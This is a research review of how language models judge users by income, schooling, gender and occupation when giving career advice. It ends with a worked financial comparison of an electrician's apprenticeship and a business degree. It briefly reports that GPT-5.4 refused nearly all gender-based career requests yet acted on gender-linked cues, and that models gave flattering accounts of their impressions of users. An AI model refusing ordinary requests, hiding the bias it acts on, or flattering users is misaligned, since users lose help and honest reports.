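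These numbers are invented, but real models can also have one kind of balance without the other. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues compared the tuned Llama 3 with Latxa, a model further trained on Basque text. Latxa spread its suggestions more evenly over different kinds of work, but it suggested some kinds almost entirely to men. The tuned Llama 3 kept the same gender ratio in every kind of work but suggested some kinds more often than others.

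In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 write career plans for invented undergraduates and told it to consider only their experience and skills. It recommended male-dominated occupations, defined as those in which over 60% of workers are men, to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. The published rates imply that only about 3% of the women's plans recommended an occupation in which over 60% of workers are women. Electrical work and software development are both male-dominated, so the result doesn't show whether the model favored or disfavored the trades.

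Training a model to reduce demographic bias may not remove its preference for prestige. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Iso and colleagues (2025), who found that models used in hiring still favoured prestigious education after training had reduced their demographic biases. Their finding is about where candidates studied rather than which occupations a model recommends, but a preference for university over an apprenticeship could persist in the same way.

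To detect both faults, an audit would need to report how often each group hears about a trade, as well as the difference between groups. It would also need some idea of the right frequency. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues used an even spread across occupations as their standard, but acknowledge that a society may not need as many architects as teachers. They add that it may be best to ask about the person's qualifications before naming any job.

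## Judging competence and character from income, schooling and job

Audits that compare only the jobs a model recommends to richer and poorer users miss other differences in treatment, such as giving one of them a simpler explanation. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined both the answers and the internal activity of three small models (Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B). The models tended to give simpler answers to users who described themselves as low-income. An internal measure of how expert the user seemed also varied with income, schooling and race, though not always in the direction expected from prejudice.

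### Finding a direction for expertise

A language model turns each word or word fragment of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer. Fuentes and Mueller wrote one set of sentences in which the user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in which the user sounds like a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). No sentence mentioned an occupation. The researchers recorded the activations at a middle layer, averaged them over each set and subtracted:

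e = average activations for expert sentences − average activations for novice sentences

The result, e, is the direction in which the activations move when a user sounds more expert. To score a new prompt, they took the activations h at its last word fragment and measured how far these lay along e:

expertise score = (h · e) ÷ length of e

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose the lists had only two numbers and e was (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt with activations (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ 5 = 4.8, and one with activations (3, 2) would score 3.4, so the user who wrote the first prompt would seem more expert. Scores can be compared only within one model. In a later test, typical scores were about 67 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.2 for Llama-3-8B.

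The researchers then checked whether this direction affects what a model writes. While the model was answering, they changed its activations:

new activations = h + α × e

Pushing towards the expert side (positive α) raised the reading level of the answers, and pushing towards the novice side (negative α) lowered it. Reading level is the average of two standard formulas, one based on sentence and word length and the other on sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. On texts that teachers had rewritten for learners of English, this average was 8.8 for the elementary versions and 10.7 for the advanced ones.

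In one example, Llama-3-8B generated an explanation of what to put in a first "pull request", a proposed change to shared computer code. With the novice push, the answer began by defining the term. With the expert push, it described the request as "a significant milestone" and recommended a description that non-technical colleagues could follow. The expert-push answer used longer words but wasn't clearly more advanced.

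The push was also very strong, since an α of 5 adds five times the difference between the average expert and novice sentence. The experiment therefore shows that moving activations along this direction can change an answer, but not that a few words about a user's income move them far enough to do so.

### What changed with the user's background

For the main test, GPT-5 wrote 100 work questions, ranging from an apprentice's to a veteran's, for each of 20 common American occupations, such as carpentry. After each question, the researchers added a detail about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". A second version also named the occupation the question came from. Each model answered every question five times, which gave 10,000 answers for each group of users.

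| Detail about the user | Internal expertise score | Reading level of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adult or child | Higher for adults | Higher for adults |
| College graduate or not | Higher for graduates, except in Gemma-2-2B | Higher for graduates |
| High or low income | Varied by model; high for low-income users in Gemma-2-9B | Higher for high-income users in most occupations |
| Race | Gemma-2-2B: higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones. Gemma-2-9B: high for Black and Hispanic users | Mostly unchanged; slightly higher for Asian users |
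| Man or woman | Varied by model and occupation | No significant difference |

The results for race and gender are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text treats the score differences as hidden bias, but the caption to its main chart reports no significant differences by race or gender.

The income result is firmer, but the expertise score doesn't explain it. Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high expertise scores, yet its answers to them tended to be simpler. If the score controlled difficulty, its answers should have been harder. Something else about the phrase "low income" must have led to plainer language, at least in that model. The model may have learned to be helpful in this way from text in which people explain things gently to those in difficulty.

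Fuentes and Mueller also tested versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. That training mostly left the order of the groups' expertise scores unchanged, but it seems to have introduced the gap in reading level between high- and low-income users.

Naming the user's occupation generally shrank the gaps in both measures. Gemma-2-9B was again an exception, as the gaps in its expertise scores often grew. Prompts that name the occupation are the fairer test of bias. Fuentes and Mueller consider income irrelevant to expertise once occupation and education are known, but the shorter prompts give neither. A user who asks a doctor's question and mentions a low income is less likely to be a doctor, so a lower score could be a reasonable guess. A gap that remains after the user has said "I'm a doctor" is much harder to justify.

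The researchers also mention that a model might treat software questions as more expert than design questions, and they link this to occupational prestige, but they don't compare the scores with prestige ratings. A test of this link would ask a model the same general question many times, changing only whether the user is a carpenter, an electrician or an accountant.

### Why a simpler answer can matter

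Suppose two 18-year-olds ask a model how student loans work before choosing between an apprenticeship and a degree. The model might give both the same recommendation but explain interest and repayment more simply to the one who mentioned a low income. That student would be less able to check the recommendation, whereas the class gaps in school counselling advice were in the recommendations themselves.

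Simpler explanations aren't always worse. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that Claude and GPT models gave more complex medical explanations to patients who stated more education, but also that the explanations were often harder to read than public-health guidelines advise. Simplifying can also make advice worse. *RephQA* (2025) found that training models to write more readable health answers often made the answers less accurate, and some lost key facts. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), a model argued against people's financial misconceptions, and those who received arguments below their level of financial knowledge corrected their beliefs by about 29 points less than those whose arguments matched it.

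Fuentes and Mueller did not measure whether the answers were accurate or useful. They also stopped each answer after 100 tokens, so they measured the reading level of only the first paragraph or two. The models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the ones most people use. The questions were about doing a job rather than choosing one.

### Impressions a model doesn't report

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, come closer to measuring quality. They had three small models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover each user's warmth and competence from the models' activations, and applied it to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. When the probe rated a user as more competent, the reply contained fewer hedging words and received a higher quality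 rating from a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. The expected number of hedging words was 50% to 69% lower at the highest possible competence rating than at the lowest, depending on the model.

This doesn't prove that the impression caused the better reply. The messages the models wrote for incompetent users were often informal or badly spelt, and an unclear question is harder to answer well. But many 18-year-olds write informally to a chat model, and they could get vaguer career advice if a model associates that style with low ability.

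When the user asked "What is your impression of *me*?", the models nearly always gave a flattering answer. These answers matched the intended level of competence only 52–57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and 75–85% for the probes.

A probe can score well without measuring what it appears to measure. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes to read a user's education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, and Chen, Wu and colleagues reported similar directions in several open models in *What Kind of User Are You?*. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later repeated the Llama-2 test without a language model, using only the words and letter patterns of the conversations. This scored 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 for the probes, so the probes might have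 detected only wording. The expertise score may have a similar problem, because "low income" and "high income" are different words and may shift the activations for reasons unrelated to expertise. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, would show how much any extra phrase moves the score.

Even a strong model may not work out a user's education from an ordinary conversation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 on 7,481 real conversations, and the model did no better than random guessing. But when users stated their socioeconomic status at the start, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models still associated them with it at the end of at least 99% of conversations. Someone who mentions a poor family early on might therefore get different answers long after the subject has changed.

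### What a job reveals about its holder

Language models can also treat a user's job as a sign of class. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on models' activations for invented users who said they were rich or poor, then applied the probes to users who mentioned only a job. Better-paid jobs tended to shift the activations towards "rich". The correlation between this shift and American hourly wages was 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, 0.43 for Magistral 24B and 0.40 for Qwen3 14B. GPT-OSS also ranked 78% of job pairs by class in the same order as American survey respondents did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

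These figures can't separate the effect of pay from that of prestige, although the weaker correlations mean that something besides pay could also have an effect. To test for prestige, researchers could compare well-paid trades with office jobs that pay the same and check whether the office workers still register as richer.

The same study tested whether models act on characteristics that they decline to discuss. GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. The researchers then put the user's favourite sports in the model's memory and had it choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female occupation. It chose the male one 82.7% of the time when the sports were associated with men and 62.5% of the time when they were associated with women. A favourite sport may reflect a person's interests as well as their gender,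 so stereotyping may not explain all of the difference. Still, cues related to gender affected GPT-5's choices even though it almost always refused to give advice based on gender.

The evidence for hidden bias is weaker in hiring. Fuentes and Mueller gave their models 111 CVs for an IT job, changing only the names to signal race and gender. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations toward the expert end of the expertise direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them toward the novice end lowered it to 24.8%. But hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. The paper's main text concludes that the internal signals did differ, but its appendix reports no significant differences in those either. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than successful ones, so the score is a poor measure of what that model selected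 for.

A developer who found a harmful association might be able to remove it while still letting the model use the user's background. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reduced bias in Gemma-2-9B by switching off selected internal features, without weakening the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. A model corrected this way could still consider a family's income when suggesting grants.

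### Condemning generalisations about who does a job

Models also judge the character of people described to them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, by the psychologists Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji, found that these judgments differed depending on whether the job involved was butcher, firefighter or construction worker. The models never rated anyone for holding one of these jobs, so the differences don't show that they looked down on any of them.

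In each scenario, a man and a woman had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. A fictional "Person X" then said that the man was more likely than the woman to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent that statement was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Vitali and Banaji averaged the four ratings and compared the averages with those of people in an earlier study. In a separate test, the man and woman had both performed surgery, and Person X said the man was more likely to be a doctor. Lower numbers in the table mean harsher judgments.

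| Occupation | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.28 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| Firefighter | 3.54 | 2.39 | 2.50 |
| Butcher | 3.48 | 1.06 | 2.85 |
| Construction worker | 3.82 | 1.54 | 3.58 |

The "hypocrisy" is that the models used the same kind of reasoning as Person X. In the main experiment, they estimated that in a pair of airline workers, the man was more likely than the woman to be the pilot, then condemned Person X for the statement about doctors. The charge isn't entirely fair, because in another experiment both models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero. If no nurses perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both operated on a patient are equally certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. This defence doesn't work for butchers, because other people carve up pigs too and most butchers are men.

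Prestige could plausibly affect these ratings, since a claim that women are less likely to hold a job may seem more insulting when the job is desirable. GPT-4o's ratings fit this idea fairly well. They were harshest for claims about doctors, then firefighters, who usually rank above butchers and construction workers in prestige surveys. Claude's ratings don't fit, because they were almost as harsh for butchers as for doctors, and mildest for firefighters. People's ratings didn't differ significantly overall among the three manual jobs, although one follow-up comparison found slightly harsher ratings for butchers than for construction workers.

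The models' answers to an earlier question predict their ratings better. Before rating Person X, each model had answered whether the man was more likely to hold the job. Claude answered yes in 61% of cases for firefighters, 1% for construction workers and none for butchers. GPT-4o answered yes in 44% of cases for construction workers, 4% for butchers and none for firefighters. Both models rated Person X more mildly for the jobs where they had answered yes more often. It is unclear why the two models answered yes for different jobs, but the wording probably had a large effect. Changing whether the man or the woman came first shifted both models' ratings substantially but had no significant effect on people's.

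## Choosing between whole lives: GPT-5.4 compared with Americans

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans mostly preferred the same lives when they chose between the same pairs of life stories. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared their choices in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* to find out whether a model's answers can help economists study what people value. They didn't ask GPT-5.4 for advice, but their results bear on the common worry that, when models give advice, they rank lives by standards most people don't share.

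### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with 28 template stories, each three to five paragraphs long. Each covers a fictional person's whole life, including family, work, hobbies and cause of death. They then varied some details at random. The person died at an age between 60 and 90, and their household income was between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical figure for their occupation. In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours. A sentence about good health appeared equally often. These variations produced 21,270 different pairs.

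In an online survey in spring 2025, respondents read six pairs of lives and answered for each, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Many did a second round about four weeks later, which repeated one pair from the first. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult US population. The weighted sample has 2,907 respondents and 29,748 choices.

GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and was told it was "an adult American, over 18 years old". In one version it had to answer immediately with a single letter, and in another it could reason first.

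### Predicting what people chose

| Who is compared | Correlation | Same choice, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 asked twice, answering immediately | 0.83 | 92% |

GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicted a random American's choice better than another American's did. This is partly because people contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the repeated pairs, so any one person's answer is a poor guide even to their own preferences.

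To separate this noise from real disagreement, Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that everyone answers at random some of the time and otherwise follows a fixed preference. On that assumption, people answered at random 30% of the time and GPT-5.4 9% of the time, or 6% when it reasoned first. Without the noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in a pair.

A model that always knew the majority's preference, but was as noisy as GPT-5.4, would correlate with people's choices at about 0.378. GPT-5.4 reached 0.326 when it answered immediately, which gives:

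share of pairs where it identified the majority preference = 0.326 ÷ 0.378 = 0.86

With reasoning, the share was 92%. Both figures are imprecise, as the data are compatible with anything from below 70% to 100%. The calculation also assumes that GPT-5.4 guesses on the remaining pairs and matches the majority on about half of them by luck.

### Expressing hardship in income

Predicting choices is easier than knowing how much people care about each part of a life. To measure that, the researchers estimated how strongly each detail affected the choices, then divided by the effect of income:

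value of a detail = effect of the detail on choices ÷ effect of (log) income on choices

The paper reports these effects only relative to people's, so a dollar example needs an invented starting point. If the hardship sentence made a life less appealing to people by as much as a 10% income cut would, avoiding the hardship would be worth $8,000 a year to them in a life with an $80,000 income. GPT-5.4, answering immediately, reacted 0.87 times as strongly as people to hardship and 1.27 times as strongly to income. Its equivalent figure would therefore be about 0.69 times as large (0.87 / 1.27), or roughly $5,500 a year.

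The table shows how far each model's valuation was above or below people's.

| Model | Longer life | Hardship at work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | +126% | +75% |
| GPT-4.1 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4o | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | −72% | +34% |

The researchers' main claim is that GPT-5.4's valuations lie within 50% of people's, but this is true only when the model answered immediately. They could not rule out that these valuations equal people's, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that they do. The 95% confidence interval for longer life runs from about −2% to +91%. People's reactions to the good-health sentence were too noisy for a useful comparison.

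Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting choices but worse at these trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may focus the model on the most noticeable parts of a story. If a model also gave too much weight to hardship when it reasoned about careers, it could discourage users from demanding jobs they would be happy to take. The evidence for this is thin because the estimate of +75% is very uncertain and the examples of hardship were stress and awkward hours, not heavy lifting or bad weather.

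People and GPT-5.4 also valued the stories' other contents, such as marriages, friendships and careers, similarly. The researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 templates was worth, apart from the details they had varied. The model's values accounted for 84% of the variation in people's values when it answered immediately, and 58% when it reasoned first.

### The claim that models value lives on a foreign scale

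*Utility Engineering* (2025) is a prominent source for the idea that models have strange values of their own. It used many forced choices to work out how models trade off different outcomes, and reports that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, a ranking few Americans would endorse.

When judging the life stories, GPT-5.4 reacted in the same direction as people to income, longer life and hardship, and most of its trade-offs were of a similar size. That would be surprising if models judged whole lives by a similarly foreign scale. GPT-5.4 couldn't have copied the survey's results, because the researchers questioned it before publishing them. GPT-4o, which had the odd ranking of nationalities, valued longer life and hardship at work about as Americans did, though with wide margins of error.

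The two findings are compatible because what makes a life good to live is a different question from whose life counts for more. Career advice depends mainly on the first question, so the nationality result is weak evidence that a model would misjudge whether a job makes for a good life.

But the resemblance to people might not carry over to advice. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to answer as an American adult, so the results show that it can estimate what Americans prefer, much as GPT-4 could estimate what Britons think of occupations. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that such trade-offs also depend on the task. They had five models choose between outcomes with no context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for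 another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that values hardship much as Americans do in a survey could value it quite differently when a user asks which job to take. The nationality ranking might not carry over to advice either.

### No separate test of occupation

The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 values a tradesperson's life less than people do, because the researchers never changed a protagonist's occupation while keeping the rest of the story the same. According to the human survey's public registration, *Living Large or Long* (Chandra, 2025), the researchers chose a realistic baseline income for each protagonist's occupation. A story about a welder, if there was one, would therefore have differed from the others in income, as well as in marriage, hobbies and illness.

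The paper also doesn't list the 28 occupations, so it is unclear whether any of the stories is about a manual worker. Its two sample stories, about a folk musician and a pastor, weren't used in the experiment because the researchers wanted to keep the real stories off the internet. The paper shows the values of individual stories only as points on a chart. With a full list of occupations and values, anyone could check whether GPT-5.4 valued any manual workers' stories less than people did, though with only a handful of stories, they couldn't separate the effect of the job from that of other details.

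### Majority preferences as a basis for advice

If a model knew which of two lives most Americans would choose, suggesting that life would be a reasonable starting point for advising someone it knows nothing about, since no other suggestion is more likely to suit them. But on average across the pairs, 20% of people would prefer the other life. The researchers' estimates also imply that about three pairs in ten divide people 70 to 30 or more evenly.

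An adviser who always recommends the majority's choice also never mentions the minority's. If 80 of 100 school-leavers would prefer an accountant's life and 20 an electrician's, this adviser would recommend accountancy to all 100. Each recommendation has the best chance of being right, but the 20 would never hear about the life they would prefer. The skilled trades are especially likely to be left out because probably only a minority prefers them, as Jobber's survey of parents suggests. Mentioning both options would take only one more sentence.

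Majority preferences may also contain prestige bias. If most people would choose a lawyer's life over a plumber's partly because lawyers have higher status, a model that has learned their preferences perfectly has also learned this bias. Its advice would then count plumbing's lower status against it, even for a user who doesn't care about status.

Knowing the individual could in principle help a lot. The researchers estimate that a perfect guess at the majority preference would match 71% of people's choices, while perfect knowledge of each person's own preference would match about 85%, with the rest being noise. Personal information did change GPT-5.4's choices, but hardly improved them. The researchers first gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and long life. With all of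 this information, its correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when it answered immediately, and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first.

That is discouraging for personal advice, but none of the eight questions asked what kind of work the respondent liked. An 18-year-old who says they hate sitting at a desk gives a model much more relevant information, and the experiment didn't test whether GPT-5.4 would use it well.

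### Growth, connection and staying near home

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied choices closer to those users bring to a chat model in *Growth First, Care Second?*. They took 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, including 1,760 about careers. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these into four broad values: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in every dilemma, without giving reasons.

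A value's winning rate is how often the model chose the option that stood for it. The researchers calculated this against each of the other three values and averaged the results, so 50% means the value won as often as it lost. The table shows the winning rate of exploration and growth minus that of each other value, in percentage points.

| Growth compared with | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
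| Connection, all forums | 12.5 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| Connection, career forum | 18.1 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| Security, career forum | 13.4 | 15.0 | 17.6 |
| Achievement, career forum | 8.1 | 4.7 | 9.5 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except DeepSeek's 4.7. The last row suggests that the models' choices didn't just reflect a preference for status, because achievement is probably the value closest to prestige, and growth did at least as well as achievement against the other values.

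This preference could affect an 18-year-old choosing between an apprenticeship with a local firm and a degree in a distant city. If the model treats the apprenticeship as the secure option near family and the degree as the chance to grow, it would tend to favour the degree even if the two paid equally well. But the same preference could lead the model to favour a trade when a bored office worker wants to retrain as an electrician, because the trade is then the new start and the office job the safe option.

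Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's, so the numbers don't show that the models favour growth too much. People who post about leaving home may already want to go, and may describe leaving more attractively than staying. The forced choice also rules out compromises, such as studying nearby.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that many models give less weight than people do to whether a moral dilemma involves a relative or a stranger. But *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found that four smaller models were less likely than Reddit users to recommend ending a relationship. In cases of abuse or threats to safety where most commenters urged the person to leave, the models did so about half as often. Reddit's voters reward blunt advice, and leaving a partner differs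 from leaving a home town, but the result doesn't fit a general tendency for models to put personal growth before relationships.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the same version of GPT-5.4 as the life-story experiment, but asked it for advice and did not tell it to answer as an American. The study used ten dilemmas adapted for ten countries, including one about an eldest child who could take a job abroad or stay to support ageing parents. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), GPT-5.4's advice was on average 0.92 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The size of that gap means little, because two other models scored the advice, while the survey covered general attitudes, such as views on obedience and divorce, rather than these dilemmas.

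Individualist advice wouldn't always steer people away from the trades either. In another dilemma, a student hates the degree their parents chose and wants to leave it for something they love. If they loved carpentry, a model that put their wishes before the family's reputation would help them enter a trade.

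## A worked choice between an electrician's apprenticeship and a business degree

Suppose the 18-year-old lives in the United States and has narrowed the choice to an electrician's apprenticeship or a business degree. An adviser can use official figures to estimate the financial value of each. Under reasonable assumptions the two are almost equal, and modest changes to those assumptions put either one ahead. Average earnings alone therefore don't justify confidently recommending either to a stranger.

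### Pay and prospects for electricians

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, the median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers. The lowest-paid tenth of electricians earned less than $42,640, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $108,510. These figures leave out the self-employed, who make up 7% of the trade. Most electricians learn through an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year and some classes.

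The Bureau projects that the number of electricians will grow by 9% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. It expects about 72,700 openings a year. About 7,600 of those come from growth, and most of the rest come from replacing electricians who retire or change occupation.

An earlier forecast of electricians' employment was fairly accurate. In 2010 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 577,000 electricians and expected 23% more by 2020, about 2.1% a year. By 2025 there were 821,000, an average increase of 2.4% a year. But their median pay, $48,250 in 2010, rose by 31% over those 15 years, while consumer prices rose by more than 40%. An adviser who correctly predicted plenty of work for electricians could still have been too optimistic about their wages.

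The work is also hard on the body. Electricians kneel and stand for long periods, work at heights and in cramped spaces, and lift parts that weigh up to 50 pounds. The Bureau calls working with electricity dangerous and lists shocks, falls and burns as common injuries, but its profile gives no injury rate.

### Pay and prospects for business graduates

Americans with a business degree had a median wage of $75,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Field of degree* (2025). About a quarter of them also had an advanced degree, which raises the median. Only 55% of business degree holders worked in an occupation that requires a bachelor's degree.

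Business graduates' prospects depend heavily on the job they get. The same page projects growth of 15% for financial managers and 5% for accountants from 2024 to 2034, but a 5% decline for customer service representatives. About 21% of business graduates work in sales or in office and administrative support. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau expects employment to fall by 1.4% in the first group and 4.0% in the second by 2035.

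New graduates often start in jobs that don't require a degree. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that 5.2% of graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed and 42.5% were underemployed in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. These figures cover all subjects, not just business. The New York Fed's *College labor market* counts graduates as underemployed if their job typically doesn't require a degree, whatever it pays, so the rate doesn't measure how many are badly off. A graduate who became an electrician would count as underemployed even on $100,000 a year.

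The $75,000 median already includes the 45% of business graduates whose jobs don't require a degree, so it also doesn't need a further deduction for underemployment.

### Calculating the value of each path

To compare the paths, an adviser has to combine the years of training, the later pay and the risk of not finishing. Present value does this by converting future money into its worth today. For each path:

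present value = sum over ages 18 to 64 of [p × F + (1 − p) × L] ÷ (1 + r)^(age − 18)

Here p is the chance of finishing, F is a year's pay minus study costs for someone who finishes, and L is the same for someone who leaves early. The discount rate, r, sets how much less a later dollar counts. At 4%, $10,000 in ten years is worth about $6,760 now.

The college costs and the pay of people without a degree come from *Is College Still Worth It?* (Abel and Deitz, 2025), an analysis by two New York Fed economists in Liberty Street Economics. Average published tuition was about $21,000 a year in 2024, but grants and tax benefits reduced the average student's total to about $30,000 over four years. A typical worker with only a high-school diploma earned about $37,500 a year in the first four years of work, and the median for such workers of all ages was $47,000.

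| Assumption | Apprenticeship | Business degree |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 years, with pay rising from $31,600 to $56,900 | 4 years, costing $7,500 a year, with no pay |
| Pay after finishing | $63,190 | $52,000 at 22, rising evenly to $85,000 at 35 |
| Chance of finishing | 60% | 60% |
| Those who don't finish | Leave after 2 years | Leave after 2 years |
| Pay after leaving early | $37,500 until they have worked for 4 years, then $47,000 | The same |

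Apprentices' pay is assumed to start at half the electricians' median and rise by ten percentage points of that median a year. Graduates' pay rises in the pattern reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The Highest-Paying Business Majors*, which used 2021 data and found that business management graduates earned $46,000 early in their careers and $75,000 in mid-career. Both numbers are higher here, so that pay over the whole career averages about $80,000, the figure Abel and Deitz give for the typical worker with only a bachelor's degree.

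The completion rates are less certain. Liberal Arts Ledger's *Day 4* puts the college non-completion rate at 40%, which gives the 60% in the table. The calculation also uses 60% for apprentices, but only to treat the paths equally. Many apprentices leave early too, possibly at a higher rate than students, so it is worth also testing lower completion rates for them.

Student debt doesn't need its own term. Borrowing delays the cost of college and adds interest, and these effects cancel out if the interest rate equals the discount rate. If the loan's rate is higher, the degree costs more than the table shows.

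| Discount rate | Apprenticeship | Business degree | Path ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,591,000 | $2,861,000 | Degree, by $270,000 |
| 2% | $1,680,000 | $1,765,000 | Degree, by $85,000 |
| 4% | $1,171,000 | $1,160,000 | Apprenticeship, by $11,000 |
| 6% | $868,000 | $806,000 | Apprenticeship, by $62,000 |
| 8% | $678,000 | $588,000 | Apprenticeship, by $90,000 |

The apprenticeship comes out ahead at discount rates above about 3.7%, and the business degree at lower rates. Abel and Deitz compare college with bonds, which have returned about 4% a year, and with the stock market, which has returned about 8%. Neither is obviously the right rate for an 18-year-old. Someone who needs money soon should use a high rate, while someone with savings and patience could use a low one.

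At 4%, the apprenticeship leads by $11,000, or less than 1%. Spread over a working life, that is about $500 a year, far less than the uncertainty in almost any of the inputs.

The averages also combine very different outcomes. At 4%, finishing the degree is worth $1,341,000 and finishing the apprenticeship $1,293,000, so the degree is worth $48,000 more to a student who is certain to finish either. Leaving after two years is worth $889,000 for the degree and $987,000 for the apprenticeship. Going straight to work after high school is worth $993,000, so a student who leaves the degree is about $104,000 worse off than if they had never enrolled, while an apprentice who leaves is about $6,000 worse off.

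### Which changes reverse the ranking

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the discount rate at 4%.

| Change | Path ahead | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Apprenticeship | $11,000 |
| 80% of students finish the degree | Degree | $80,000 |
| 40% of apprentices finish | Degree | $51,000 |
| Graduates earn 10% more | Degree | $72,000 |
| Graduates earn 10% less | Apprenticeship | $93,000 |
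| Graduates earn $47,000 for their first five years | Apprenticeship | $34,000 |
| The degree takes five years | Apprenticeship | $54,000 |
| The student pays full tuition of $21,000 a year | Apprenticeship | $52,000 |
| The student pays no tuition | Degree | $12,000 |
| Electricians earn $74,550, the median in manufacturing | Apprenticeship | $128,000 |
| Electricians lose 5% of their pay to unemployment | Degree | $22,000 |
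| Electricians stop working at 60 | Degree | $23,000 |

Very small changes reverse the order. The degree moves ahead if graduates earn 1.3% more, if 63% of students finish instead of 60%, or if fewer than about 57% of apprentices finish.

Tuition matters less than public debate might suggest. Adding $10,000 to the total price of the degree lowers its value by about $7,600, while raising the student's chance of finishing by ten percentage points adds about $45,000.

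Injuries also have little effect on the average, which shows a weakness of the method. If one electrician in 20 had to leave the trade at 45 for work that paid $47,000, the value of the apprenticeship would fall by only about $2,000. The injured electrician would lose about $79,000 in present value, and the calculation wouldn't include pain or disability.

The two values are so close that most of the calculation's other simplifications could change which one is higher. It leaves out taxes, which would take a larger share of the graduate's higher pay, and it counts no income from part-time work for students. It uses median pay, so it doesn't reflect the earnings of a graduate who becomes a chief executive or an electrician who builds a successful firm. It also assumes that the 18-year-old would do as well as the people who chose each path before, although good students may earn more whatever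 they study.

### The case for the degree

Advocates of college usually begin with lifetime earnings. Abel and Deitz estimate that the median graduate gets a return of 12.5% a year on the out-of-pocket cost of college and the wages given up while studying. The typical graduate earns over $32,000 a year more than a worker with only a high-school diploma. If the out-of-pocket cost rose from $30,000 to $112,000, the return would still be 9.2%.

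The case for the degree is strong when the alternative is going straight to work, but much weaker when the alternative is learning a trade. Abel and Deitz compare graduates with all workers who stopped at high school, whose median pay is $47,000. The median electrician earns $16,000 more. Under the assumptions above, choosing the degree over the apprenticeship would return only about 5% a year for someone who could finish either, which is more than bonds return but less than shares. An adviser who quoted the 12.5% return to a student with an apprenticeship offer would be using the wrong comparison.

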